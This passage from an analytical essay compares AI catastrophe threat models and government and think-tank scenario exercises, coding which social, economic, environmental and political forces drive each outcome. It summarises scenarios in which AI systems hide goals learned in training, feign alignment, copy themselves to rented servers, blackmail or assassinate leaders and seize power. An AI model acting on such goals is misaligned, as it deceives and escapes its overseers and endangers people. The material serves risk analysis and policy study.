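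*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) makes a related argument without narrating a scenario. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales assumes that no single state or company dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody builds an AI that seeks unlimited resources. These assumptions rule out the usual takeover story. Bales then argues that AI causes several kinds of harm, that these harms interact, and that together they lead to catastrophe.

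The interaction works mainly by making society worse at solving problems. In the clearest example, if AI raises unemployment and inequality, more people try to join the elite, both to escape relative poverty and to share its power. The elite doesn't have room for them all, so some try to overthrow it with support from a public that feels left behind. Unrest and attempted coups then weaken the state. Bales takes this mechanism from Peter Turchin and, in a somewhat different form, from Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Repeated AI accidents and attacks could also exhaust hospitals and ministries, much as COVID-19 left British health services with little spare capacity. Rich people might do nothing, because private hospitals and gated communities protect them. Disinformation could leave people unable to agree on what the problem is.

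Unemployment, unrest and weak states are therefore both drivers and accelerants. Competition is another, since groups that refuse to hand decisions to AI lose out to groups that do. Climate change is left out deliberately, and a footnote gives the climate impacts of AI as an example of what the non-exhaustive list of harms omits. Blackouts are listed as a possible result of AI accidents, but the main argument does not build on them, so the environmental code is "effect".

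Bales also connects the gradual account to the sudden one. Sceptics about AI takeover doubt that an AI system would be able to defeat humanity, or would want power enough to try. Both doubts are weaker in a society already in polycrisis. A few powerful people may already have given their AI systems a great deal of control, so the systems would need less ability and less ambition to take the rest. A divided public and a weak state would also find it harder to notice the danger and respond. If that is right, accounting for unemployment and state capacity could change an estimate of takeover risk.

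Still, the paper is meant only to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve attention. It does not estimate how likely any of the links are.

### A failure analysis from October 2026

In the most recent document, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine which barriers would have to fail before AI could cause one of three permanent outcomes: human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or the loss of human influence over the future. They do not tell a story about how this would happen. They insist that evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. For instance, a global economic crash does not show that civilisation would collapse, and a collapse does not show that everyone would die.

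They separate the risk into two parts:

P(permanent outcome) = p × (1 − Q) + r

Here p is the probability of a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe, and Q is the probability that humanity then avoids all three permanent outcomes. r is the probability of reaching a permanent outcome without any such catastrophe, for example through a slow loss of influence. Sienicki and Sienicki do not put numbers on these, but the formula helps show where a driving force could act. Competition between AI companies might raise p by weakening safety tests. Poverty or distrust might leave p unchanged but lower Q, because a poor and divided society would find it harder to rebuild.

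The codes are based on the chapters about outcomes, pathways and the motives of AI systems. Competition can lead companies to test less and release sooner, though liability and the commercial value of reliable products can have the opposite effect. Military automation may leave less time to check whether an attack is real. When several things fail at once, economic losses can limit rebuilding and a loss of trust can hinder cooperation. Failures in services such as electricity and water could spread to others, and energy is also a resource an AI system might try to acquire.

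This row looks fuller than it should because nearly every claim in the analysis is about what could happen under some conditions, and a catalogue of possibilities will include more drivers than a single story. A "driver" code here means only that the analysis describes a mechanism, not that it predicts the mechanism will decide the outcome.

### The codes

The first table gives the role of each kind of driver, with the factor that decided the code.

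| Document | Social | Technological | Economic | Environmental | Political |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Effect: reform movements miss their target | Driver, accelerant: influence-seeking systems | Driver, accelerant: cautious states fall behind economically | Driver, accelerant: a natural disaster could start the collapse | Driver, accelerant: cautious states fall behind militarily |
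| Carlsmith | Driver, brake: backlash and ethical limits | Driver, both: power-seeking systems, better monitoring | Driver, both: competition, cost of accidents | Driver, accelerant: climate change as a reason to use risky AI | Driver, both: rivalry, new laws and bans |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Effect in the race ending; probably a brake in the slowdown ending | Driver, accelerant: automated AI research | Driver, accelerant: investment in data centres | Setting: electricity is sufficient | Driver, both: arms race, export controls |
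| Kasirzadeh | Driver, accelerant: distrust and riots | Driver, accelerant: AI-driven cyberattack | Driver, accelerant: lost jobs, market collapse | Driver, accelerant: blackouts | Driver, accelerant: rival blocs, no joint response |
| Bales | Driver, accelerant: unrest, disinformation | Driver, accelerant: AI takes over more tasks | Driver, accelerant: unemployment, inequality | Effect: blackouts | Driver, accelerant: weak states, concentrated power |
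| Sienicki and Sienicki | Driver, accelerant: loss of trust | Driver, both: autonomous systems, technical safeguards | Driver, both: competition, liability | Driver, accelerant: failures of electricity and water | Driver, both: military pressure, oversight |

Most of the cells contain a driver, and no column contains only effects. On this evidence, well-known threat models treat society as part of what causes a catastrophe. However, the five headings are broad and a single driver is enough to fill a cell, so a document with a full row can still leave out specific factors. The second table checks for five of these.

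| Document | Energy | Climate | Public debt or taxes | Population | Public consent or revolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Effect |
| Carlsmith | Effect: AI could seize or attack supplies | Driver, accelerant | Absent | Absent | Driver, brake |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Setting | Absent | Absent | Absent | Effect; probably a brake in one ending |
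| Kasirzadeh | Driver, accelerant | Absent from the scenario | Driver, accelerant | Absent | Driver, accelerant |
| Bales | Effect | Absent | Absent | Setting: skilled migration, in a footnote | Driver, accelerant |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Driver, accelerant | Absent | Absent | Brake on extinction: people live far apart | Driver, accelerant |

The taxes column shows why a keyword search would be a poor substitute for reading. Carlsmith uses the word "tax" in the phrase "alignment tax", which means the extra cost of making an AI system safe, not a tax paid to a government.

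The population column has the fewest entries. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that people are spread across the world in very different circumstances, which would make it hard for any disaster to kill everyone. This barrier to extinction depends on where people live, but none of the passages considers how many workers, soldiers or taxpayers a country has, or whether a country with too few of them would hand more of its work to AI.

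### Does the expected pattern hold?

The hypothesis was that economic and political competition would be common in these documents, and that the environment, public finance and population would be rare. Competition is a driver in all six, though its form varies from an arms race in *AI 2027* to rival trading blocs in Kasirzadeh's scenario. But it is rare in the MIT AI Risk Repository, probably because a classification lists the race as one entry among hundreds of harms, whereas someone explaining why people would build something dangerous needs to include it.

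Public finance and population appear as rarely as expected. The result for the environment is less clear, because four of the six rows include an environmental driver. Two are failures of electricity or water supply, which count only because the category includes the built environment. The other two are a natural disaster that Christiano mentions in a list and the rising oceans that make Carlsmith's decision-makers impatient. No document describes a drought, a heatwave or a shortage of electricity limiting what AI developers can do.

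A second reader could easily dispute two of these environmental codes:

- **The natural disaster in *What failure looks like*.** It is one of several interchangeable shocks, and a war or a cyberattack would do just as well. A strict reader would delete only the disaster, find that the collapse still happens, and code it as setting. The code here is "driver" because the rule for causes that are each sufficient is to delete them together.
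- **The blackouts in Kasirzadeh's scenario.** They clearly change the course of events, so the disagreement would be about the column. The grid fails because of a cyberattack, and a reader could reasonably call that technological. The grid itself is part of the built environment, and the collapse starts when it stops working.

If the second reader were right about both, the environmental column would have two drivers instead of four, and the hypothesis would fit the sample better.

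The three works without rows would probably strengthen the first half of the pattern. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, Hendrycks and colleagues cover subjects including competitive deployment and organisational failure. Bales cites Kulveit and colleagues for the idea that a society run by AI instead of people would pay less attention to what people want. Davidson and colleagues write about coups, which are political by definition. These descriptions don't show how the three works treat energy, taxes or population.

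### Takeover and gradual accounts

The takeover accounts and the gradual ones share many drivers but place them at different points. In *AI 2027*, and in much of Carlsmith's argument, economic and political forces act on the people who build and deploy AI. A company with a rival close behind shortens its tests, and a dangerous system gets out. In the accounts by Kasirzadeh and Bales, the same kinds of force act mainly on everyone else, by making society too poor, divided or badly governed to cope with the harm. Christiano's post includes both effects, since competition spreads the systems and dependence on them prevents recovery.

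Because of this difference, the same driver can lower the risk of catastrophe in one scenario and raise it in another. For Carlsmith, public anger lowers the risk, because a company that expects a backlash has a reason to be careful. It probably does so in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* as well. For Kasirzadeh and Bales, it raises the risk, because riots and coups weaken the institutions that would have to respond. A protest outside a data centre might do both, by delaying the next model and bringing down the only government willing to regulate it. None of the six documents works through a case like that.

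Job losses also play different roles in fast and gradual scenarios. In *AI 2027*, at least up to May 2027, they are an effect of AI progress but not a driving force, because events move too quickly for unemployment to influence them. In the gradual accounts, lost wages have years to cause unrest and weaken states. The assumed speed of AI progress therefore determines which social and economic forces can matter. This is a reasonable defence for leaving some of those forces out of fast scenarios, but it depends on the assumption about speed being right.

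### Brakes

All six documents include at least one check that could slow the path to catastrophe, but these checks seldom work. In Christiano's account, some states slow AI development and fall behind. Kasirzadeh's basic income falls short. Bales mentions most of the checks only in footnotes: dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation, AI might make governments more effective, and a polycrisis might make people more wary of a takeover. The paper then sets these aside because its subject is what happens when things go badly wrong. Carlsmith is more open to the checks succeeding, perhaps because an argument with probabilities has to include the chance that nothing terrible happens. *AI 2027* includes a check that works in one of its two endings.

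Few of these threat models include working brakes, partly because they were written to show how a catastrophe could happen, which requires explaining why nothing stopped it. The sample is therefore not evidence that brakes usually fail.

Almost all the forces that slow AI down in these scenarios are responses to AI, such as a new law after an accident, a boycott or an export control. Forces that begin elsewhere nearly always make things worse. For example, a natural disaster starts the collapse, or rising seas lead people to use a risky technology. The main exception is a brief qualification by Carlsmith, who expects people to become able to build AI that rivals or exceeds human abilities "absent catastrophe, deliberate choice, or other disruption of scientific progress". A depression, a war or a long energy crisis could fit under "other disruption", but none of the coded passages describes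 one that slows AI down.

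## Do government and think-tank exercises cover more?

Government and think-tank exercises cover more driving forces than most threat models do. In one scenario, a trade war and a recession cut funding for larger AI models. In others, the electricity grid cannot keep up with demand, or an ageing population makes governments reluctant to restrict AI. But most of these forces appear in scenarios that do not end in catastrophe. The catastrophic scenarios depend mainly on rivalry between the United States and China and on what the AI systems are like, much as *AI 2027* does.

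The comparison covers two sets of written scenarios and two kinds of tabletop game, in which players act out a crisis or a competition. One reader coded them with the same rule used for the threat models.

### The British government's scenarios

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contains five scenarios that officials developed in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit, with advice from more than 70 experts. The officials wanted other departments to test policies against difficult futures, so they left out any new action by the British government and any scenario that was largely benign. They also commissioned a small study of public reactions, in which participants ranked safety above making AI more capable.

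An updated set followed in June 2026, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Officials built both sets from critical uncertainties, the drivers they judged most important and hardest to predict. The 2023 set had five, and the new one has six:

- Capability: how quickly AI improves, and whether computing power, data or algorithms hold it back.
- Distribution and model access: how many companies and countries can build the best systems, and who can use them.
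- Security: whether AI acts as intended and stays under control, and how well attackers can exploit it.
- Adoption: how widely people use AI, how much freedom they give it and whether they trust it.
- Labour displacement: whether AI replaces workers or helps them.
- Global cooperation: whether countries work together on AI or compete.

Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty, and the ends of the scale mark the range GO-Science considers plausible for 2030.

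| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

AI progress slows in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but in Open Frontier anyone can download powerful models, and attackers outpace defenders. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches the average person at most mental work. It mainly helps workers in Augmented Growth and mainly replaces them in Transformation Economy. In Take-Off, the most dangerous scenario, AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and the leading system has hidden goals picked up in training.

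Labour displacement is the new uncertainty, added after reviewers pointed out that the 2023 set mixed up how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs. Officials also merged two of the 2023 scenarios, both about advanced AI that does not act as intended, into Take-Off. They then added Augmented Growth in the free place to better balance risks and opportunities.

None of the six uncertainties is environmental. GO-Science calls its framing "deliberately techno-political" and acknowledges that effects on society have no axis of their own. Loneliness, for example, comes up only under adoption. GO-Science also warns that energy, data and computing power could be a significant constraint in many futures, and that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if distrust led governments to intervene. But the scenarios exclude intervention by the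 British government, so they leave out the case in which distrust might affect adoption in Britain most.

The stories contain more driving forces than the six headings suggest. In Slow Burn, AI share prices fall sharply in 2028. Credit and business investment shrink, many start-ups collapse, and the British economy slows without entering a recession. AI developers then put more effort into selling existing models, which helps China catch up, and they cut back on safety research. The crash therefore drives events in the scenario, but it does little to slow AI itself. GO-Science attributes that slowdown to shortages of computing power and data and to the limits of current model designs. In an annex, it goes further and asserts that a downturn would not prevent particularly severe risks. It gives reasons why a crash would probably be milder than the one in 2008, but no reasons why the severe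 risks would remain.

Public opposition has different effects in different scenarios. In Slow Burn, populist parties campaign against AI, and some organisations decide not to use it. In Transformation Economy, protests are large and AI has become the decisive political issue, yet adoption gets the highest possible score. Mass protests achieve nothing in Take-Off either. According to the annex, GO-Science assumes in every scenario that neither regulation nor a public backlash has stopped the spread of AI, so the failure of the protests in Take-Off is an assumption rather than a finding.

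In Augmented Growth, a shortage of electricity limits AI, which happens in none of the six threat models. Demand outgrows the grid and the data centres, and the resulting lack of computing power is one reason people keep their jobs. But Augmented Growth is the most hopeful of the five scenarios. In Take-Off, physical limits have mostly "not been an issue".

Public finance gets slightly more attention in these exercises than in the threat models. In Transformation Economy, income tax revenue falls and welfare costs rise as people lose their jobs. This has no further consequences by 2030, so public finance is coded as an "effect".

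### Ten endings from a European think tank

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote five scenarios for policymakers in *The future of AI* (2025), part of the project *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated AI research makes progress fast or progress remains gradual, and in whether a single organisation dominates development or many compete. Each scenario has two endings.

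| Scenario | What sets it apart | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Data and funding run short | *A bright winter*: AI is modest but useful. *Decentralised mayhem*: freely available models fuel cyberattacks |
| Big AI | A few American companies dominate | *The agent economy*: Europe develops a rival. *Silicon blackmail*: the companies threaten to leave Europe |
| Diplomacy | An AI incident brings governments together | *Licensed utopia*: a treaty limits who may build advanced AI. *Unstable pause*: mistrust weakens the agreement |
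| Arms race | The United States and China treat AI as a strategic weapon | *Hot war*: China invades Taiwan. *Multipolar world*: a nuclear standoff ends in an uneasy truce |
| Take-off | AI takes over its own development | *The cognitive revolution*: AI mostly serves people. *Loss of control*: AI seizes power |

CFG's scenarios draw on more than the two axes. CFG says it began with 25 factors, of which it names 22, and chose nine as the core of its scenarios. Five of the nine are about technology, such as whether AI can greatly speed up AI research and whether anyone knows how to keep very capable systems aligned with their developers' goals. The other four are about who leads and whether states race or cooperate, so none of the nine is social or environmental.

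CFG considered several social and economic factors but left them out of its final nine. It wanted core factors that were as independent of one another as possible, so it set aside some as "upstream" causes and others as "downstream" results. A public backlash, defined as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely, was upstream because it would make a treaty more likely. A global economic crisis was upstream because it would make it harder to pay for larger models. Job losses were downstream because they depend on how well AI can work on its own.

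This is a reasonable way to avoid counting the same influence twice, but an upstream factor is still a driver under the coding rule. Someone who specifies only whether a treaty exists can explore a world with one, but will not learn what persuaded governments to sign it. Energy, public finance and population are not among the 22 named factors, although CFG lists power shortages as one reason the growth of computing power slows in its projections.

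The stories include some of the missing factors. In Plateau, a trade war and a looming recession scare off investors, and the lack of money and data stops companies from training ever-larger models. None of the six threat models includes an outside economic shock like this that slows AI development.

Public pressure matters most in Diplomacy. A model called Nova copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000, mainly through scams and theft, before its developer shuts the copies down. The damage is small, but the public is alarmed, and governments hold an emergency summit and fund joint safety research. In Arms race, people in several countries demand to know what their governments are building, with little effect. In Take-off, a narrowly contained bioterrorist attack leads to furious protests and stricter control of biology laboratories, but companies keep handing their work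 to AI. People are angry in all three scenarios, but Diplomacy is the only one in which the anger comes when governments are already becoming willing to cooperate. CFG makes this timing one of the scenario's starting assumptions.

Two further drivers are easy to miss because each depends on a single sentence:

- **Ageing.** In *Decentralised mayhem*, campaigners ask European governments to regulate freely available models. With ageing populations and rising healthcare costs, the governments see these models as a lifeline and refuse. A research collective later breaks the safeguards on one of them, hackers use the unprotected versions, and a wave of cyberattacks follows. Ageing is one of several reasons for the refusal, so it is a weak driver, but none of the six threat models mentions it at all.
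- **Electricity.** In Arms race, a shortage of power holds up new American data centres. The president fears that China will pull ahead and starts a secret national AI project. A shortage that might have slowed AI development therefore makes the race worse.

### Who gets a seat in the games?

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game about an AI race in which players make decisions for the United States, China, and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Across 43 games, the facilitators often saw players reach international agreements that proved fragile, and unexpected crises could change the course of play. The game is designed to explore rivalry between states and between companies, so that rivalry is both a driver and an accelerant. The game has no row in the table of codes below because its players make up much of the plot as they go.

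RAND's exercises begin much later, when the disaster is already under way. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour game for ten to 16 people. The players act as senior members of the US National Security Council, the president's main forum for security decisions, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits the United States, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set about a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure for unknown reasons.

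Players act mainly by discussing options prepared by their imaginary staffs and recommending a response to the president. Their recommendations differed widely and were often incompatible, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI system. Many thought that if a rogue AI system was responsible, it might already have spread too far for an effective response. They wanted faster analysis of AI systems, backups for critical infrastructure and a plan written before the crisis.

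Smith and colleagues have a good reason for starting so late, since they think the effects of advanced AI are too uncertain for the government to deal with most of them in advance and policy will therefore probably develop through crises. But players who arrive after the attack has begun cannot slow the race, change how companies test their models or find out why nobody noticed the danger sooner. The exercise also cannot show whether the players' advice would have worked, because RAND wrote both turns of the scenario beforehand.

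No player in this game represents voters or the companies that run power grids and other networks, although players noted that the government would need information from the owners and operators of the affected systems. The US Treasury may have been represented, because its secretary normally attends the real committee, but none of the main takeaways is about how to pay for the backups or how an attack on this scale would affect the government's finances.

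The cast is narrow partly because of what RAND wants to learn. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each exercise in the series as an acute crisis for American "national or economic security", so economic shocks are within the series' scope. But the players are still there to advise on security. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which covers a later exercise on biological threats, proposes monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities, better disease surveillance, and more intelligence and counterintelligence.

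By October 2025, RAND had run these games 52 times across nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours, according to RAND's Rich Girven. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. Repeating the games brings in people with different experience, including policymakers, academics and company leaders, but it does not add missing roles if every player is still cast as a security adviser.

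The written scenarios had a broader group of contributors. Officials from the Treasury and from departments such as energy, health, education and defence took part in workshops for the 2026 British set. Members of the public reacted to the 2023 scenarios, but only after experts had chosen the critical uncertainties.

### Do the broad exercises reach catastrophe?

The table compares each full set of scenarios with the most catastrophic scenarios in that set. RAND's scenario stops before reaching an outcome, so its political code is based on what changed the players' recommendations.

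| Exercise | Social | Technological | Economic | Environmental | Political |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, all five | Driver, brake: opposition limits adoption | Driver, both: rapid progress, better safeguards | Driver, accelerant: pressure to adopt, cuts to safety research | Driver, brake: grid shortages | Driver, both: arms race, shared standards |
| Take-Off only | Driver, accelerant: people approve AI decisions they barely understand | Driver, accelerant: hidden goals | Driver, accelerant: pressure to adopt | Setting: few physical limits | Driver, accelerant: arms race |
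| CFG, all ten endings | Driver, both: public pressure, ageing | Driver, both: automated research, alignment methods | Driver, both: lack of funding, pressure to adopt | Driver, accelerant: power shortage | Driver, both: rivalry, treaty |
| *Hot war* only | Effect: protests achieve little | Driver, accelerant: automated military command | Driver, accelerant: dependence on Taiwan's chips | Driver, accelerant: power shortage | Driver, accelerant: rivalry over Taiwan |
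| *Loss of control* only | Driver, accelerant: people stop overruling AI | Driver, accelerant: hidden goals | Driver, accelerant: companies without AI fall behind | Setting: data centres use as much power as small cities | Driver, accelerant: race overrides safety |
| RAND, *Robot Insurgency* | Effect: society disrupted | Driver, accelerant: uncontrolled AI agents | Effect: economies damaged | Effect: AI controls water and power systems | Driver, direction open: whom the government blames |

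Together, the full sets of scenarios include every kind of driver. But the catastrophic scenarios include none of the brakes, and only one of them, *Hot war*, includes the environment as a driver.

The two scenarios in which AI takes control, or is close to it, depend heavily on the technical axis. In the British set, Transformation Economy and Take-Off both have the lowest score for cooperation and high scores for adoption and labour displacement. They differ most in security, where Transformation Economy scores 4 and Take-Off scores 1. Open Frontier is nearly as insecure as Take-Off, but its AI is much less capable, and it ends in serious damage instead of a possible takeover. On these scores, a catastrophe needs AI that is both very capable and badly controlled. But five scenarios are too few to prove this, especially when the same people produced both the scenarios and the scores.

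The two Take-off endings by CFG make a cleaner comparison because they share the same history up to early 2030, including the economy, the protests and the governments. Only the AI systems' hidden goals determine which ending follows. In *The cognitive revolution*, the systems broadly act in people's interest. In *Loss of control*, most of them have only been pretending to do so. They assassinate or blackmail political and business leaders, then build a successor that confines humanity to protected zones.

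Other driving forces also affect the outcome. In *Take-Off*, officials give the system control of critical infrastructure because they are in an arms race and dismiss the warnings. Without the race, a system with the same hidden goals might have done much less harm. *Hot war* depends even more on politics. It branches off from *Multipolar world* when China invades Taiwan instead of blockading it, and it ends with both countries close to nuclear war.

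The method accounts for some of the link between catastrophe and fast progress. Both teams used morphological analysis, which discards combinations of factors that seem implausible or inconsistent. CFG rejected an arms race without automated AI research because it thought AI would not become a top security priority without the rapid gains from automation. It also treated alignment as less critical when AI research is not automated. A slow-moving catastrophe therefore had little chance of reaching the final ten scenarios.

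Covering more driving forces does seem to make these scenarios less detailed. The British scenarios end in 2030, and the possible catastrophe in Take-Off gets only a few sentences in an outlook to 2040. In that outlook, AI might launch cyberattacks, disrupt infrastructure or persuade powerful people, and in the most extreme case this could be an existential threat. Unlike *AI 2027*, the outlook doesn't describe how one event leads to the next. GO-Science deliberately keeps its scenarios general so that departments can add their own detail, as the health department did with three of them.

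The lack of depth matters most for gradual disempowerment. Of the British scenarios, Transformation Economy has the fullest account of lost jobs, falling tax revenue and political anger, and people in it overrule AI less and less often. Its outlook is that humans will probably become increasingly disempowered even if the AI systems remain secure. GO-Science does not explain how the lost jobs or weaker public finances would contribute to this, or whether angry voters could stop it.

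The extra driving forces and the takeover also rarely appear in the same scenario. Take-Off and *Loss of control* both happen during an economic boom, with enough electricity to sustain it. In the CFG version, the stock market crashes after the bioterrorist attack, but the rest of the economy still grows. Neither set includes a highly capable AI system with hidden goals in a country that is running out of money or electricity, so neither can show whether such a shortage would delay a takeover or make it easier.

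## Is the focus on technical mechanisms a mistake or a sensible division of labour?

Focusing on technical mechanisms makes sense for researchers who want to know how an AI system could escape human control. It is less useful for predicting whether a system will escape, because that also depends on who builds it, who gives it power and who tries to stop it. How much less useful it is depends mostly on how fast AI improves.

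Critics of this focus often call it technological determinism. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes a strong form, in which technology dictates social change, from a weaker one, in which society also affects technology but technical momentum has more influence. Researchers can concentrate on technical mechanisms without believing either, just as a biologist can study how tobacco smoke damages lung cells without denying that taxes affect how many people smoke.

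### Capability and goals as necessary conditions

An AI takeover requires a system that is able to take over and has goals that would lead it to try. Social factors such as wages, interest rates and elections can make a takeover more or less likely, but they can't produce one by themselves. On this argument, technical researchers are right to begin with capability and goals.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the reasoning behind the technical focus but reject its conclusion. According to that reasoning, AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and eventually people lose control of them. Those who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment instead. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that capabilities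 will probably keep growing, but they would rather limit how much power AI systems get.

CFG's two *Take-off* endings fit the necessary-condition argument well, since only the systems' hidden goals determine which one happens. But by that point in the story, companies have already handed much of their work to AI. Access to power is also a necessary condition, because a system with hostile goals on an isolated computer can't take over anything. Companies, officials and courts help decide what AI systems may connect to.

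A defender of the technical focus can answer that a capable enough system would steal or buy whatever access it needed, or persuade people to grant it. This argument is strongest for AI far beyond human ability and weakest for AI that depends on people to give it power. It doesn't apply to gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) looks for the social causes of technical failures. Kilian defines structural risks as dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within a wider system of incentives, unequal power and chains of events. Some of these risks begin with social structures, as when a company releases a misaligned model without proper testing because a competitor is close behind. Others begin with an AI system that changes society, and the most dangerous are feedback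 loops between the two. An investigator who looked only at the untested model would record a technical accident and miss the competitive pressure that led the company to release it.

Kilian gives the historical example of unrestricted submarine warfare, which all sides regarded as unthinkable before Germany adopted it in the First World War and the others followed. The example shows how quickly competition can remove a restraint that looked firm. But Kilian treats most AI risks as having structural causes, and such a broad category is of little help in deciding which structures to study.

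### If AI progress is fast

The speed argument goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that would surpass people at every intellectual activity (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better successor and set off an "intelligence explosion", a process now called recursive self-improvement. If this process takes only a year or two, forces that work over decades will have changed little before the decisive events. Everyone who will enter the workforce by 2040, for example, has already been born.

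The best recent evidence of fast progress is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. METR reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, along with figures on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

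Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If capability grows twice as fast and the growth of computing power hasn't changed, the methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, which gives a simple formula:

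research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Doubling output with the same computing power requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Researchers also use up the easiest ideas sooner when they work faster, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12. If better models keep speeding up the researchers who build the next ones, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

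The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. But the speed argument depends on the acceleration continuing, not on an exact doubling, and a year of faster progress at one company isn't enough to establish that it will continue.

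Very fast AI progress would justify leaving out only slow forces. A bank run can happen within days, and a government can announce export controls overnight. *AI 2027* is one of the fastest scenarios, yet it depends heavily on the rivalry between the United States and China.

Slow forces also determine the conditions in which a fast scenario begins. A country that starts 2027 with heavy debts and a distrustful public may respond to an AI emergency quite differently from a rich and united one, even if neither debt nor trust changes during the emergency. The deletion test used for the coding tables would miss this effect because it holds each factor at its starting level. To detect it, an author would have to start the same story in a different country or under different conditions.

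### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the speed argument that fast progress in AI research doesn't mean fast change in the world. Like Sarma and colleagues, they point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that electricity took decades to raise factories' productivity. A company has to turn a new method into a product, and then people have to adopt the product and reorganise their work around it. The essay cites a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, but trying a technology is still different from depending on it.

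The essay also contains evidence of the social restraints that many threat models leave out. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo had a cautious safety culture and did well, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor think the companies' approaches to safety affected their success. They admit that social media turned out differently, partly because it is much harder to trace a harm to a recommendation algorithm than a crash to a car. Harm from an AI system that slowly weakened public institutions would probably be similarly hard to trace.

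*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the thesis more directly, arguing that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. It also argues that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

This is a good reason to doubt that AI will quickly replace most workers, but a weaker reason to doubt a takeover that starts inside an AI company. The company can use a new model for research as soon as training ends, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt it. METR measured the results of such internal use. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their original essay, although an arms race is one of the most common drivers in catastrophe scenarios.

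They now expect slow adoption to protect against fewer risks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, they point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. To protect against misuse, they rely on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and adapt. Building resilience includes finding software flaws in schools, hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. This takes money, new laws and cooperation between agencies, which they consider the American federal government bad at providing. Their comparatively hopeful view of AI thus depends on a political driver they themselves describe as weak.

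In September 2026, Narayanan responded to an Anthropic chart about the automation of its research. Narayanan argued that companies can automate many tasks without making faster progress, because people still have to do the work between the tasks. METR's estimate, published two months later, suggests that progress has sped up anyway. But Narayanan made an exception for "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI improves itself without people, and suggested that regulators should focus on it because it could break human control. Both sides therefore see the closed loop as dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and whether it would lead to superintelligence.

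### Mechanisms that work in many futures

A technical mechanism can operate under very different social conditions. Goal misgeneralization, for instance, could occur in an American or a Chinese model, during a boom or a recession. An account of the mechanism therefore remains useful whoever wins an election, unlike one that depends on a particular candidate winning. Jedlička accepts part of this defence, on the grounds that technologically determinist accounts draw attention to hard constraints, such as the energy AI systems need, which will almost certainly apply in any future.

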